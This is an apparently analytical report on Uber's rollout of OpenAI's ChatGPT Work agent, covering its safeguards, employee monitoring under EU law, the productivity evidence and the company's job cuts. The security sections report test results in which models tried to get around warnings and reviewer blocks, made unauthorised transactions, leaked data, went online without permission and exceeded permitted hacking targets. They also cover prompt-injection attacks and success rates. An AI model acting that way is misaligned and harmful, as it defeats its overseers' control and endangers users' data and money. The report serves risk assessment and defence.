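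Models have become harder to fool since then. The software developer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. Willison still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. That seems right, because a well-funded criminal might succeed where volunteers failed.

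### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tests its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It deliberately makes the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The model does the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when it should stop and ask the user. Users get this policy by default.

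| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

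The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but its data leaks by only a little over a third. It did not reduce Astra's leaks. This is plausibly because a purchase more obviously calls for approval than copying a confidential figure into a document, which looks like ordinary work. The failure rates in these tests are far higher than Uber should expect from everyday tasks, since OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes.

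GPT-6.1 Sol, the default model at Uber's rollout, failed 4.3% of the time in OpenAI's safety stress test for operating a computer, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. When GPT-6.1 Sol met a warning, such as a message denying access, it tried to get around the warning in 23.5% of cases, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that this test covers mostly low-stakes situations and leaves out other safeguards that would stop many of the attempts.

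Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. OpenAI then published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so Uber's staff may already be using a model that behaves differently from the one they started with.

OpenAI tests its models for prompt injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns by practising against other models. GPT-Red's hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and in 0.21% against Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 selected attacks and got higher rates, 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, partly because it allowed 15 attempts per scenario and measured the chance that at least one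 would work.

TechRepublic cautions that GPT-Red's rates are not the probability of a real breach. But a low rate can matter in a large company. Suppose a hidden instruction works once in a thousand attempts, and an attacker exposes 1,000 employees' agents to it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a message that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, so the true chance is probably lower.

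OpenAI also estimated how often serious misbehaviour happens in normal use by rerunning 50,319 of its own staff's Codex tasks with GPT-6 Sol. Its monitoring software flagged 42 of them (0.083%) for actions that, roughly, a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. If 30,000 Uber employees each gave the agent five tasks a month and the same rate applied, Uber would have about 125 such cases a month. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the rate comes from programming tasks at OpenAI and Uber's default is a newer model.

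The most alarming incidents of 2026 happened in security testing. OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September another agent went online without permission and ran for about two and a half hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. In a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, models went beyond the permitted targets 19 times, and OpenAI reports that two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents in that exercise were told to break into simulated networks, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a finance department. But it does show that a written instruction to stay within limits is not enough, even when it names what is out of bounds.

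### What each safeguard can stop

**Access rights** stop a marketing assistant's agent from opening payroll files that she cannot open herself, but they don't protect files that are shared too widely. Most large companies have some confidential documents that any employee could read and that stay private only because nobody looks for them. An agent that searches everything its user can open may find them in seconds. Uber would have been wise to tidy up its sharing settings before October, but it has not said whether it did.

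**Plugin restrictions** let administrators choose which applications the agent can use and block sensitive actions in them. If Uber allowed the agent to draft emails but not send them, no mistake or hidden instruction could make the plugin send one. This protection is strong because it does not depend on the model's judgement, but it removes a useful feature. The agent might still be able to click "Send" on Gmail's website if administrators left its browser enabled. An agent allowed to edit shared documents can also put a confidential figure in one.

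**Network limits** control which websites the agent's browser and scripts can contact. They can stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to upload a file to an unknown site, but they cannot prevent a leak through a permitted service such as Slack. OpenAI also lets a company restrict access to ChatGPT to network addresses it has approved. This makes a stolen password less useful but does not limit what the agent does for a legitimate user.

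**Human approval** works best when the request contains everything the user needs to judge it, such as the recipient and text of an email. It is weak against earlier errors, such as using the wrong column in the delivery dashboard. It also depends on the model asking for approval. OpenAI trains its models to ask, but *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's safety document, says that an employee who checks 93% of the time before doing something risky "does not inspire confidence". Users who have approved many harmless requests in a row may also stop reading them.

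**Automatic review** may catch some of the remaining 7% in the figure that *GPT-5.6 The System Card* criticises. A second model checks important actions in connected tools before they happen and can block them. OpenAI says this helps to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. The second model is useful because it lacks the first model's bias towards finishing the task. But it can misjudge an action, and it may lack the information that a Slack channel includes people who should not see a salary.

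The first model may also try to get around a refusal. In an office-like test that began just after the reviewer blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. OpenAI saw no such attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the reviewer approves actions it should block.

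**The Compliance API** gives a company records of its staff's conversations with ChatGPT Work and of the agent's actions. (An API lets one program get data from another.) It cannot prevent a leak by itself, but investigators could use the records afterwards to find out which agents had read the malicious email and what they did next. Uber would need software to search the records, because more than 30,000 employees would produce too many for people to read.

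None of these safeguards will reliably catch a wrong total, because adding up the wrong figures doesn't break any rules. Someone who knows the work has to check the total.

### Uber's own gateway for agents

Uber had already built controls for other agents. Its engineers connect those agents to company systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent discover and use tools. Teams used to build their own connections to Uber's more than 10,000 internal services, without common rules or a clear view of which data the agents were reading. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* describes the central gateway that replaced those connections. The gateway sits between the agents and the services and has a registry of approved tools.

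A program scans Uber's services, uses a language model to write a description of each possible tool, and adds the tools to the registry, disabled. The team that owns a service must review and enable each tool before any agent can use it, according to Port's *Inside Uber's software factory*. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway checks whether the person, service or agent has permission, passes on the request and removes personal data from the response by default. It also blocks changes to critical services and logs the calls it lets through.

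Uber also gives agents identities that can be traced to a person. If an employee's agent asks another agent to query a database, each step carries a temporary digital pass that lists everyone and everything involved so far. Without the pass, the database might record only the last agent, and nobody could tell who started the request.

The design is careful, particularly the rule that new tools start out disabled. In October, the gateway served more than 5,000 tools in over 800 groups. Uber has not published how often the filter misses personal data or how many harmful actions the gateway has blocked. Port found no public accounts of incidents caused by an agent at Uber, which could mean there were none or that Uber kept them private.

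Neither description of the gateway mentions ChatGPT Work, so it is unclear whether the gateway covers it. UA.News reports that OpenAI worked closely with Uber on the integration, and Uber could have connected the agent to the gateway as an approved integration. In that case, staff might reach trip or driver data through ChatGPT Work, with Uber's permission checks and filters in place. But if the agent uses OpenAI's standard plugins for Gmail and Google Drive, its requests probably go from OpenAI's servers to Google without passing through Uber's gateway. Uber would then depend on OpenAI's and Google's controls. Uber may well use both routes, with the gateway for internal databases and the plugins for office applications.

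### What Uber can see of its employees' work

Uber can use the Compliance API to retrieve what an employee asked the agent, what it answered and what it did. The administrator's console also shows each person's spending. Uber has said it will track how staff use the agent and whether it helps them. It has not said whether it will study individuals or only teams, whether managers will see the results, or how long it will keep the records.

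The strongest argument for keeping records of the agent's actions is security. A company that cannot reconstruct what an agent did cannot tell customers whose data leaked, and it may not be able to repair the damage. Auditors may also need to know how a figure got into a financial report. The records can protect employees too, because if the agent deletes a shared folder, the log can show that the employee asked for something else.

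Conversations with an agent can be more revealing than finished work. An employee may ask it to explain a term she is embarrassed not to know, or to help her word a complaint about her manager. If she expects her manager to read these conversations, she will probably stop asking, and the agent will become less useful to her.

Usage figures can also put pressure on staff. Uber's leaderboards for engineers rewarded heavy use of AI. A manager who sees that one analyst ran 100 tasks and another ran 5 may conclude that the second is resisting change, when the agent may just be bad at the work that analyst does. If staff believe that low use will count against them, some will give the agent pointless tasks, which costs money and distorts the data Uber wants to learn from.

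Uber could avoid much of this by separating the two purposes. A small security team could read individual conversations after an incident or a specific warning, and the people evaluating the rollout could see only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. Uber may already do this, but it has not published its policy.

### The rules in Europe

Uber has its international headquarters in Amsterdam and office staff in other European countries, where the law limits how it can use these records. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employee's conversations with the agent are personal data, so Uber needs a legal ground for collecting them. Consent is rarely enough, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Companies usually rely instead on a legitimate interest, such as security, which they must weigh against the employee's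 privacy.

The GDPR also requires Uber to tell employees what data it collects and why, to keep no more than it needs, and to give them a copy of their data on request, with some exceptions. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to employees' rights, Uber must assess that risk before the monitoring starts. Britain has kept broadly similar rules since leaving the EU.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a worker whose employer read his private messages on an account meant for clients. The court told national courts to consider whether the employer gave notice, how much it read, what reason it had and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. By that standard, searching the logs for a known malicious email is much easier to justify than reading an employee's conversations to see whether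 she works hard enough.

In some countries, employees also have a collective say through works councils that staff elect. Dutch and German law generally require an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing a system that can monitor behaviour or performance. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block ChatGPT at a company where staff used private accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. ChatGPT Enterprise lets the employer see what staff do, so the same reasoning would probably favour the works council. Uber has not said whether it consulted any works councils before the rollout.

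The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Keeping logs of ChatGPT Work probably does not make it high-risk, but if Uber used another AI model to score employees from those logs, that model probably would be.

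## Does an agent like this make office staff more productive?

An agent like this probably saves office staff some time, but nobody has shown how much time ChatGPT Work saves at Uber or whether the company earns more because of it. Evidence from outside Uber is fairly good for short tasks such as writing a memo, weaker for the output of whole departments, and weakest for profit. Most of that evidence is about chatbots and assistants, which do less on their own than agents do.

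### Use, time, output and profit

People often confuse four measures of AI at work: use, time saved, output and profit. Suppose an analyst at Uber spends five hours a week on a pricing report. If she gives the job to the agent, that counts as use. If she then needs only two hours, including the time to instruct the agent and check the result, she has saved three hours. Her team's output rises only if the report is still as good and she spends those three hours on something else the team needs, rather than on repairing a colleague's AI-written spreadsheet or writing a second report that nobody reads. Profit rises only if the extra work is worth more than the agent costs.

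Suppliers publish usage more than any other measure because they record it automatically. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed usage data from OpenAI's Codex and found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. A 13-fold rise in output tokens does not mean that OpenAI's lawyers do 13 times as much legal work.

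They also report that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first months of 2026. This figure is based on what people asked for, so it doesn't show whether they could use the result or saved time.

### What Uber has claimed

In Uber's best-known statement on the question, its president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on the Rapid Response podcast in May 2026 that it was "very hard to draw a line" from AI usage figures to, for example, 25% more useful features for consumers. He allowed that Uber might "implicitly" be shipping more. McLaughlin, in *Uber COO Says AI Lacks ROI*, quotes him as adding that without such a line the costs become "harder to justify". The headline goes further than Macdonald, who could not connect usage to output but did not say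 that Uber had found no return.

According to Fortune, Macdonald was talking about engineers and Claude Code, so his remark is not evidence about office work. But software development leaves an unusually complete record of who changed what and when, so if Uber could not trace the benefit there, it will have more trouble tracing it in office work such as planning and reporting.

Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, was more upbeat in August, saying on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that nearly all engineers used AI coding tools and that code output per engineer had doubled. He also said there was "a lot more nuance" to the measurement and that Uber was trying not to get ahead of itself. His caution was justified, since more code does not necessarily mean better software.

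Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), published the same day, attributed slower hiring partly to "AI-related productivity gains". This is closer to a claim about profit, since hiring fewer people reduces spending on salaries. Uber also credited its reorganisation, but it did not estimate the AI gains or explain how it separated the two effects. On the call, Krishnamurthy said that the AI investments "should" result in productivity gains, and a company can slow hiring because it expects gains that it has not yet made.

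For staff outside engineering, Uber has published time savings only from the Agentic Pods. The ChatGPT Work pilot produced figures on use alone.

### The results of 4 November

The highlights of Uber's next quarterly results, published on 4 November (Uber, 2026), do not mention ChatGPT Work. Neither does the summary of the earnings call in *UBER Q3 Earnings Call Highlights AV Expansion and Mobility Challenges* (Zacks Equity Research, 2026), which covers driverless cars, driver shortages and groceries. As of early December, Uber and OpenAI do not seem to have published the data they promised on adoption and results.

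The third quarter ended on 30 September, three weeks before the rollout, so its accounts could reflect only the pilot, if anything, but they provide a baseline. One of Uber's reported cost lines includes finance, accounting, human resources, legal, information technology, and shared research and development. These costs rose 13% in a year, to $1.082 billion, while gross bookings, the total value of what customers paid through the platform, rose 20%. As a share of bookings, the costs therefore fell from 1.93% to 1.81%. If the share had stayed at 1.93%, Uber would have spent about $73 million more in the quarter.

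A growing company's overheads usually rise more slowly than its sales, since a firm with 20% more trips does not need 20% more tax lawyers. It would therefore be a mistake to credit AI with that $73 million. The same reasoning will apply to the results for the first full quarter after the rollout.

Even a worthwhile gain would be hard to find in Uber's profit. Suppose the agent frees one hour a week for each of 30,000 employees, who work 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time is worth $80:

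30,000 × 1 × 46 × $80 ≈ $110 million a year

That is about $28 million a quarter, or 1.2% of the $2.3 billion in operating income that Uber reported by its preferred measure, which leaves out some costs. That measure had grown by $629 million in a year for many reasons, so the earnings reports probably won't show any time soon whether the agent makes office staff more productive.

### Experiments with chatbots and assistants

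The best way to measure a tool's effect is to give it to a random group of people and compare them with the rest. Several early studies did this or something close to it. Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT on professional writing tasks. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant that suggested replies to customer support staff, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants.

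| Study | People | Comparison | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Random access | 40% less time per writing task |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support staff | Access at different dates | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | Random access | 25% faster on suitable tasks, but less accurate on one chosen to mislead the AI |

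These studies are out of date because their models were far weaker than GPT-6.1 Sol. The differences they found between workers may hold up better than the average gains. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design* (2026) notes in its literature review that newer and less skilled customer support staff accounted for most of the gain, while experienced workers gained very little.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to Uber's situation. The researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies would get an assistant built into the software they already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, the 80% of people with access who used the assistant spent two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. But the researchers found no change in the amount or mix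 of tasks that people did, so employers could not easily tell how employees used the time they evidently saved.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, to official job records. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates ruled out an average effect above 1%. The surveys predate office agents.

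Self-reported time savings can also be unreliable. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Current tools would very likely do better, but people may still misjudge their own speed. A satisfaction survey at Uber would have the same weakness.

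### What newer studies add

Recent experiments still find gains, which still depend on who is working and on what. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design* reports a randomised trial in which product managers and designers made a fixed series of changes to the design of a social media app. Those with AI tools finished 20% faster and rated the tasks 16% easier. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, whereas professional designers saved time only on the hardest one, presumably because they could already do the simple edits quickly. The 20% figure covers only participants who completed the tasks, so it overstates the benefit if the tools caused some people to give up and understates it if they helped slow people to finish.

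AI can improve how staff work without improving the result for the customer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved the interaction between staff and customers but not how well customers' problems were resolved. It also disrupted the routines of the best performers. If Uber's agent had similar effects, a manager who looked only at the speed or tone of messages would see an improvement and miss these problems.

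There is little comparable evidence on general-purpose agents. None of these experiments gave office staff a tool that works for hours across their applications and followed whole departments for months. Agents might save much more time than the assistants did, because they finish a job instead of suggesting the next sentence. More mistakes might also go unnoticed in a finished file. The effect sizes from these experiments are a rough guide to what Uber can expect, and quite possibly an underestimate.

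### What agents can do and what companies earn

Capability tests have advanced much faster than the experiments. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score is probably the better guide for Uber's staff, because their default model at the rollout was slightly weaker than Astra.

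The success rate rose sharply in 13 months, to 41.3%, but an agent that succeeds that often still saves only a modest amount of time. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes by hand, and that giving the agent instructions and checking its result takes her 15 minutes. If the result is bad, she throws it away and does the task herself. At a 41.3% success rate, she would spend about 50 minutes per task on average, saving about 10.

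| Agent's success rate | Average time with the agent | Difference from 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 73.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes lost |
| 21% | 62.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes lost |
| 41.3% | 50.2 minutes | 9.8 minutes saved |
| 80% | 27.0 minutes | 33.0 minutes saved |

She breaks even if the agent succeeds 25% of the time, because the 15 minutes are a quarter of the time the task would have taken. In practice she will save some time by keeping the good parts of failed attempts. She will also miss some errors, which measuring only her working time leaves out.

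Most office tasks are smaller than a freelance project, and agents should succeed at them more often. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested AI systems with a standardised exam in office software. Codex with GPT-5.5, a model older than the ones ChatGPT Work has used, scored 68.8%, against a human reference score of 95.5%. The same model scored 32.6 percentage points lower when it had to answer in one go, without running and repairing its work. The agents lost many points on details that most of Uber's finance department would not care about, such as exact style names and colour values.

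Much less has changed at the level of whole companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the 39% in its November 2025 survey. These figures rely partly on managers' guesses and count a tiny effect the same as a large one, so the effect could have grown at the companies that already had one. But if agents had begun to transform the finances of many more companies by the summer, the share would surely have risen.

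### How both can be true

Checking an agent's output takes up some of the time the agent saves. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) surveyed people about coding agents, and 67 of them gave a substantive answer about how they had lost time. Of these, 49% described wrong or poor output that often looked plausible at first, and 18% described having to verify the output. Some said checking could take more time than the agent had saved. This was a small, mostly technical group answering a question about lost time, so the percentages do not mean that half of agent output is bad.

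Colleagues can also lose time, which a person's estimate of her own savings leaves out. In the same study, 55% of 299 respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected came from AI, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. That is 4% of a 40-hour week, slightly more than the 3% that the Danish workers thought they were saving. The two groups are too different to compare directly, but losses of this size could cancel a modest gain. If an Uber manager produces a 20-page plan in ten minutes and six colleagues each spend half an hour working out what it means, the agent saves the manager time but takes three hours from the colleagues.

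Waiting for other people also limits how much an agent can speed up a process. Suppose a department's budget takes ten working days, two for preparation and eight for waiting for approvals. An agent that cuts preparation to half a day makes that step 75% shorter, but the budget is ready only 15% sooner, after eight and a half days. The department would save more time if somebody with the authority to do so dropped an unnecessary approval.

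Economists have seen such delays with earlier technologies. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on office agents, cites the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021). Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation. The costs are immediate but the benefits arrive later, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. The theory is plausible, but a dip supports it only if productivity later rises, and until then anyone selling AI can use it to explain away almost any disappointing year.

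Some real gains don't appear in the accounts. An employee who no longer has to finish her email at nine in the evening is better off, and Uber may be too if she stays in the job longer. A decision based on better figures may save money that no one attributes to the agent. Among the technical agent users in *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, 51% said that agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said that agents had raised it. Profit also depends on what the agent costs. In August, Fortune pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which a resource gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending rises.

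### Access for everyone or selected projects?

Uber has tried both, the first with the October rollout and the second with the Agentic Pods.

Open access lets employees find uses that no manager would have listed. An engineer who visits a department for two weeks will notice the big monthly report, but probably not the dull 20-minute job that one person in the Lisbon office does every Thursday. There are tens of thousands of such jobs, and none is worth a separate project. Data on Codex use offer some support for this view. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of users worked with skills and that more than 10% ran at least three agents at once at some point each week, so a substantial minority had changed how they worked. However, most Codex users sought out the tool, while many of Uber's new users did not seek out ChatGPT Work.

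Many people also seem to benefit little from access alone. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model improved performance on average, but very unevenly. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain. The benefit depended on skill in getting answers from the model, filtering them and checking them, and people who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. Adding conceptual maps of the subject made the results more equal. The participants were stand-ins for people early in their careers, so the study may exaggerate how much an experienced accountant, who can recognize a wrong balance, would struggle.

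*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues more generally that most office workers can already get AI tools, and that the obstacle is now how they fit them into their work. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, in which six months of individual access cut time spent on email by a decent two hours a week but did not change what people's jobs consisted of. One person with an AI assistant cannot eliminate a meeting that eight others attend, or merge two reports that belong to different departments.

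Naga drew the same conclusion from the pods, though based on a few selected results. Redesign can also cause wider problems than an analyst automating her own report badly, because a faulty agent in the middle of a company-wide process affects everyone who depends on it.

Open access will probably bring Uber many small savings, but large ones will require someone to change the process around the agent. The two methods work best in sequence, with open access first. If forty people in different countries build nearly the same skill for reconciling restaurant payments, Uber has found a good candidate for a pod and forty people who know where the difficulties are. Uber's plan to watch which workflows emerge fits this approach. The skills library and the training also provide a mild form of the guidance that helped Anand and Idan's weaker participants.

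### How volunteers can inflate a pilot

Uber has not said how it chose the 1,000 people in its pilot. If they volunteered, their results could be much better than the whole workforce's, even if every figure is correct. People who volunteer for a new tool tend to be keener on it and are often better at using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* says that younger employees often drive the adoption of such software, so volunteers may also differ in age.

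In this invented example, 20% of 30,000 employees are enthusiasts, who were a little more productive before the agent was introduced. All 1,000 volunteers come from this group.

| | Enthusiasts | Everyone else | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Reports per month without the agent | 12 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Reports per month with the agent | 15 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| True gain | 25% | 5% | 9.6% |

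During the pilot, the volunteers each write 15 reports a month. The 29,000 employees outside it, who include the remaining enthusiasts, average 10.3. A manager who compares the two groups will find that people with the agent are 45% more productive, but part of that gap existed before anyone had the agent.

A more careful manager compares the volunteers with their own earlier work and finds a gain of 25%. That figure is correct for the volunteers, but it is more than two and a half times the gain the company will see when everyone has the agent. If she plans for 25% more reports, she will fall short by 1.6 reports per person each month.

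The bias can also run the other way. Managers sometimes fill a pilot with the people who have the most tedious work or the most spare time, and early users encounter faults that the supplier later fixes. Outsiders can't correct for any of this without knowing how Uber chose its participants.

### An evaluation Uber could run

A company can avoid comparing volunteers with non-volunteers by choosing at random who gets an agent. Alibaba did this in August 2024 with an AI agent that answered customers while staff supervised. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to the agent and left 345 to handle their chats alone. The experiment covered 680,676 chats over 17 days. Alibaba gave everyone the agent the next day, so the experiment delayed the full rollout by less than three weeks.

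Uber may have missed its best chance to do the same by announcing access for everybody. It can still stagger the things that make access useful, such as training, department-specific skills, connections to internal data and visits from the team that continues the pods' work. For example, it could randomly divide 240 teams of 25 people into three waves of 80 teams, starting eight weeks apart, with a similar mix of departments and countries in each. Uber could then compare teams that have the extra help with those still waiting for it, which would be the second and third waves for the first eight weeks and the third wave alone for the next eight.

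A trial of the agent should assign training by whole team, because colleagues share skills. If one analyst gets the training and a colleague nearby does not, the colleague will soon copy her best skill, and the difference between them will shrink for a reason unrelated to the agent's value.

Uber would have to choose the outcomes before the first wave begins, or it will be tempted to report whichever figure improved. They should be things the department already cares about:

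- In finance, the number of days needed to close the monthly accounts, and the corrections made afterwards.
- In operations, the time between noticing a problem in a city and deciding what to do about it.
- In marketing, the number of pages published and the faults found on them later.

An agent can easily make work both faster and worse, so errors need to be measured separately from speed. Each month, experienced staff could grade a random sample of reports without knowing which teams had received the extra help. Employees could also keep a short weekly diary of the time they spend writing instructions, checking the agent's work, and dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

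The comparison must include everyone in each team, even those who never open the agent. Otherwise the result will again mostly reflect the enthusiasts. Including everyone makes the average effect smaller, but Uber can use it to estimate the time saved by each additional regular user. If the training raises the share of regular users from 30% to 50%, and the trained teams save 0.4 hours more per person each week, then the additional users are 20% of staff and each saves about two hours a week (0.4 ÷ 0.2). That estimate is too high if the training also helped people who were already regular users.

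An average of 0.4 hours is only 1% of a working week, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide it, so Uber would need hundreds of teams and records from before the trial. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) calls the logistical cost of such field experiments "extraordinary" and proposes simulating employees with AI to narrow down the options first. The cost is a serious objection for a company with 80 employees, but less so for Uber, which is large, already runs controlled experiments on its AI tools for customer support, and has plenty of people who know how to analyse them. Microsoft studied its early 2026 rollout of coding agents with staff surveys and internal data, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

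The main drawback for Uber's staff would be that the last 80 teams wait 16 weeks for training. They would have the agent in the meantime, and by their turn Uber would know which parts of the training to drop.

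## Is the rollout connected with Uber's job cuts?

Neither Uber nor OpenAI has linked ChatGPT Work to any job cut. Uber decided on its largest cut of the year seven weeks before the October announcement and did not give AI as a reason. Earlier in 2026, however, it had named AI as a reason to hire fewer people and, more vaguely, to cut customer service staff.

| Date | Decision | Size | What Uber said about AI |
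|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Slower hiring | No figure | Spending on AI would rise, and slower growth in staff would offset it |
| 3 June | Cuts in the People and Places division | 23% of the division, under 1% of all staff | Unrelated |
| 22 July | Cuts in customer service | 10% of the department | One of three reasons |
| 2 September | Cuts across the company | About 10% of all staff, some 3,300 jobs | Nothing |

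### What Uber said each time

The May statement is the clearest. On Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether AI was supplementing existing processes or replacing them. Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, didn't choose between the two, but he said slower headcount growth would offset the rising investment in AI tools. He argued that this would be well worth it if every employee could get 20%, 50% or 100% more done, but he was describing a bet and had no measured result to report. Krishnamurthy, the finance chief, added that Uber was trading off extra AI spending against additional hiring.

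Uber was therefore talking about people it would not hire. Its workforce still grew by about 2,600 in the first half of the year, though some of those people may have joined through acquisitions. Uber's advertised jobs fell from more than 800 in early June to more than 500 in late July, which fits a hiring slowdown, but companies also take down advertisements when they fill jobs.

The June cuts hit human resources, recruitment, workplace facilities and culture. They affected less than 1% of Uber's 34,000 employees, or fewer than 340 people. Jill Hazelbaker, who had become Uber's president three weeks earlier, wrote to the affected teams about overlapping responsibilities and unclear ownership. According to Transport Topics' *Uber Cuts 23% of People Division as New President Takes Over*, many of the posts were senior, and a spokesperson said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

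In July, Uber linked a layoff to AI for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs, citing ‘embrace’ of AI*. A spokesperson said the cuts were meant to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration and "continue to embrace AI". But in an internal message, Megha Yethadka, who runs the customer service department, wrote that although her staff had made some progress with AI, the department was too complex and divided for the technology to work well at scale. She said Uber had to fix the organisation first and "layer AI on" afterwards.

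By Yethadka's account, the cuts prepared the department for AI. She did not write that AI had already taken over the departing employees' work. Some coverage missed this distinction. HCAMag called AI efficiency the "primary driver", and the headline of *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) described Uber as dropping the staff "in favor of using AI". CX Dive (2026) reports that Khosrowshahi told investors in August that reductions of about 10% to 20% in a few parts of the company had brought modest savings. He also called customer support a clear example of how AI can make a company more efficient without lowering quality.

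In his public September message to staff, *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, Khosrowshahi (2026) wrote that years of growth had left the company with too many layers and too much coordination. Uber removed jobs that consisted mainly of coordination, merged teams, and halved the number of "micro-teams", in which a manager has only one or two people. It also cut the number of employees seven or more levels below the chief executive by 20%, and told almost all remote staff to move to an office. Khosrowshahi does not mention AI. He promises to reinvest the savings in growth, innovation and "the capabilities that will matter most", a phrase too vague to show whether AI is included.

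Just over a week later, Khosrowshahi did mention AI, telling a Goldman Sachs conference that it had partly led to "real tailwinds" for productivity, according to *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He did not say that these gains had made the 3,300 jobs unnecessary.

### Did the agent replace the people who left?

The dates make it very unlikely that ChatGPT Work replaced these employees. The June cuts came five weeks before OpenAI launched the product. By 2 September it had been on sale for eight weeks, and at Uber only the 1,000 people in the pilot are known to have had it. To replace 3,300 colleagues, each pilot user would have had to do the work of 4.3 people. Uber has also published no evidence that ChatGPT Work took over employees' tasks before they left, or that the departments that used it most lost the most people.

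Other AI tools, such as those used to automate 9,000 support workflows, could have replaced some of the customer service jobs. But the number of workflows doesn't show how many jobs were replaced, and Uber has not said how many hours of work those workflows had taken. It would help to know how many enquiries the department handled per employee before and after July, and how many of those customers had to write again.

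### Cuts made in expectation of AI

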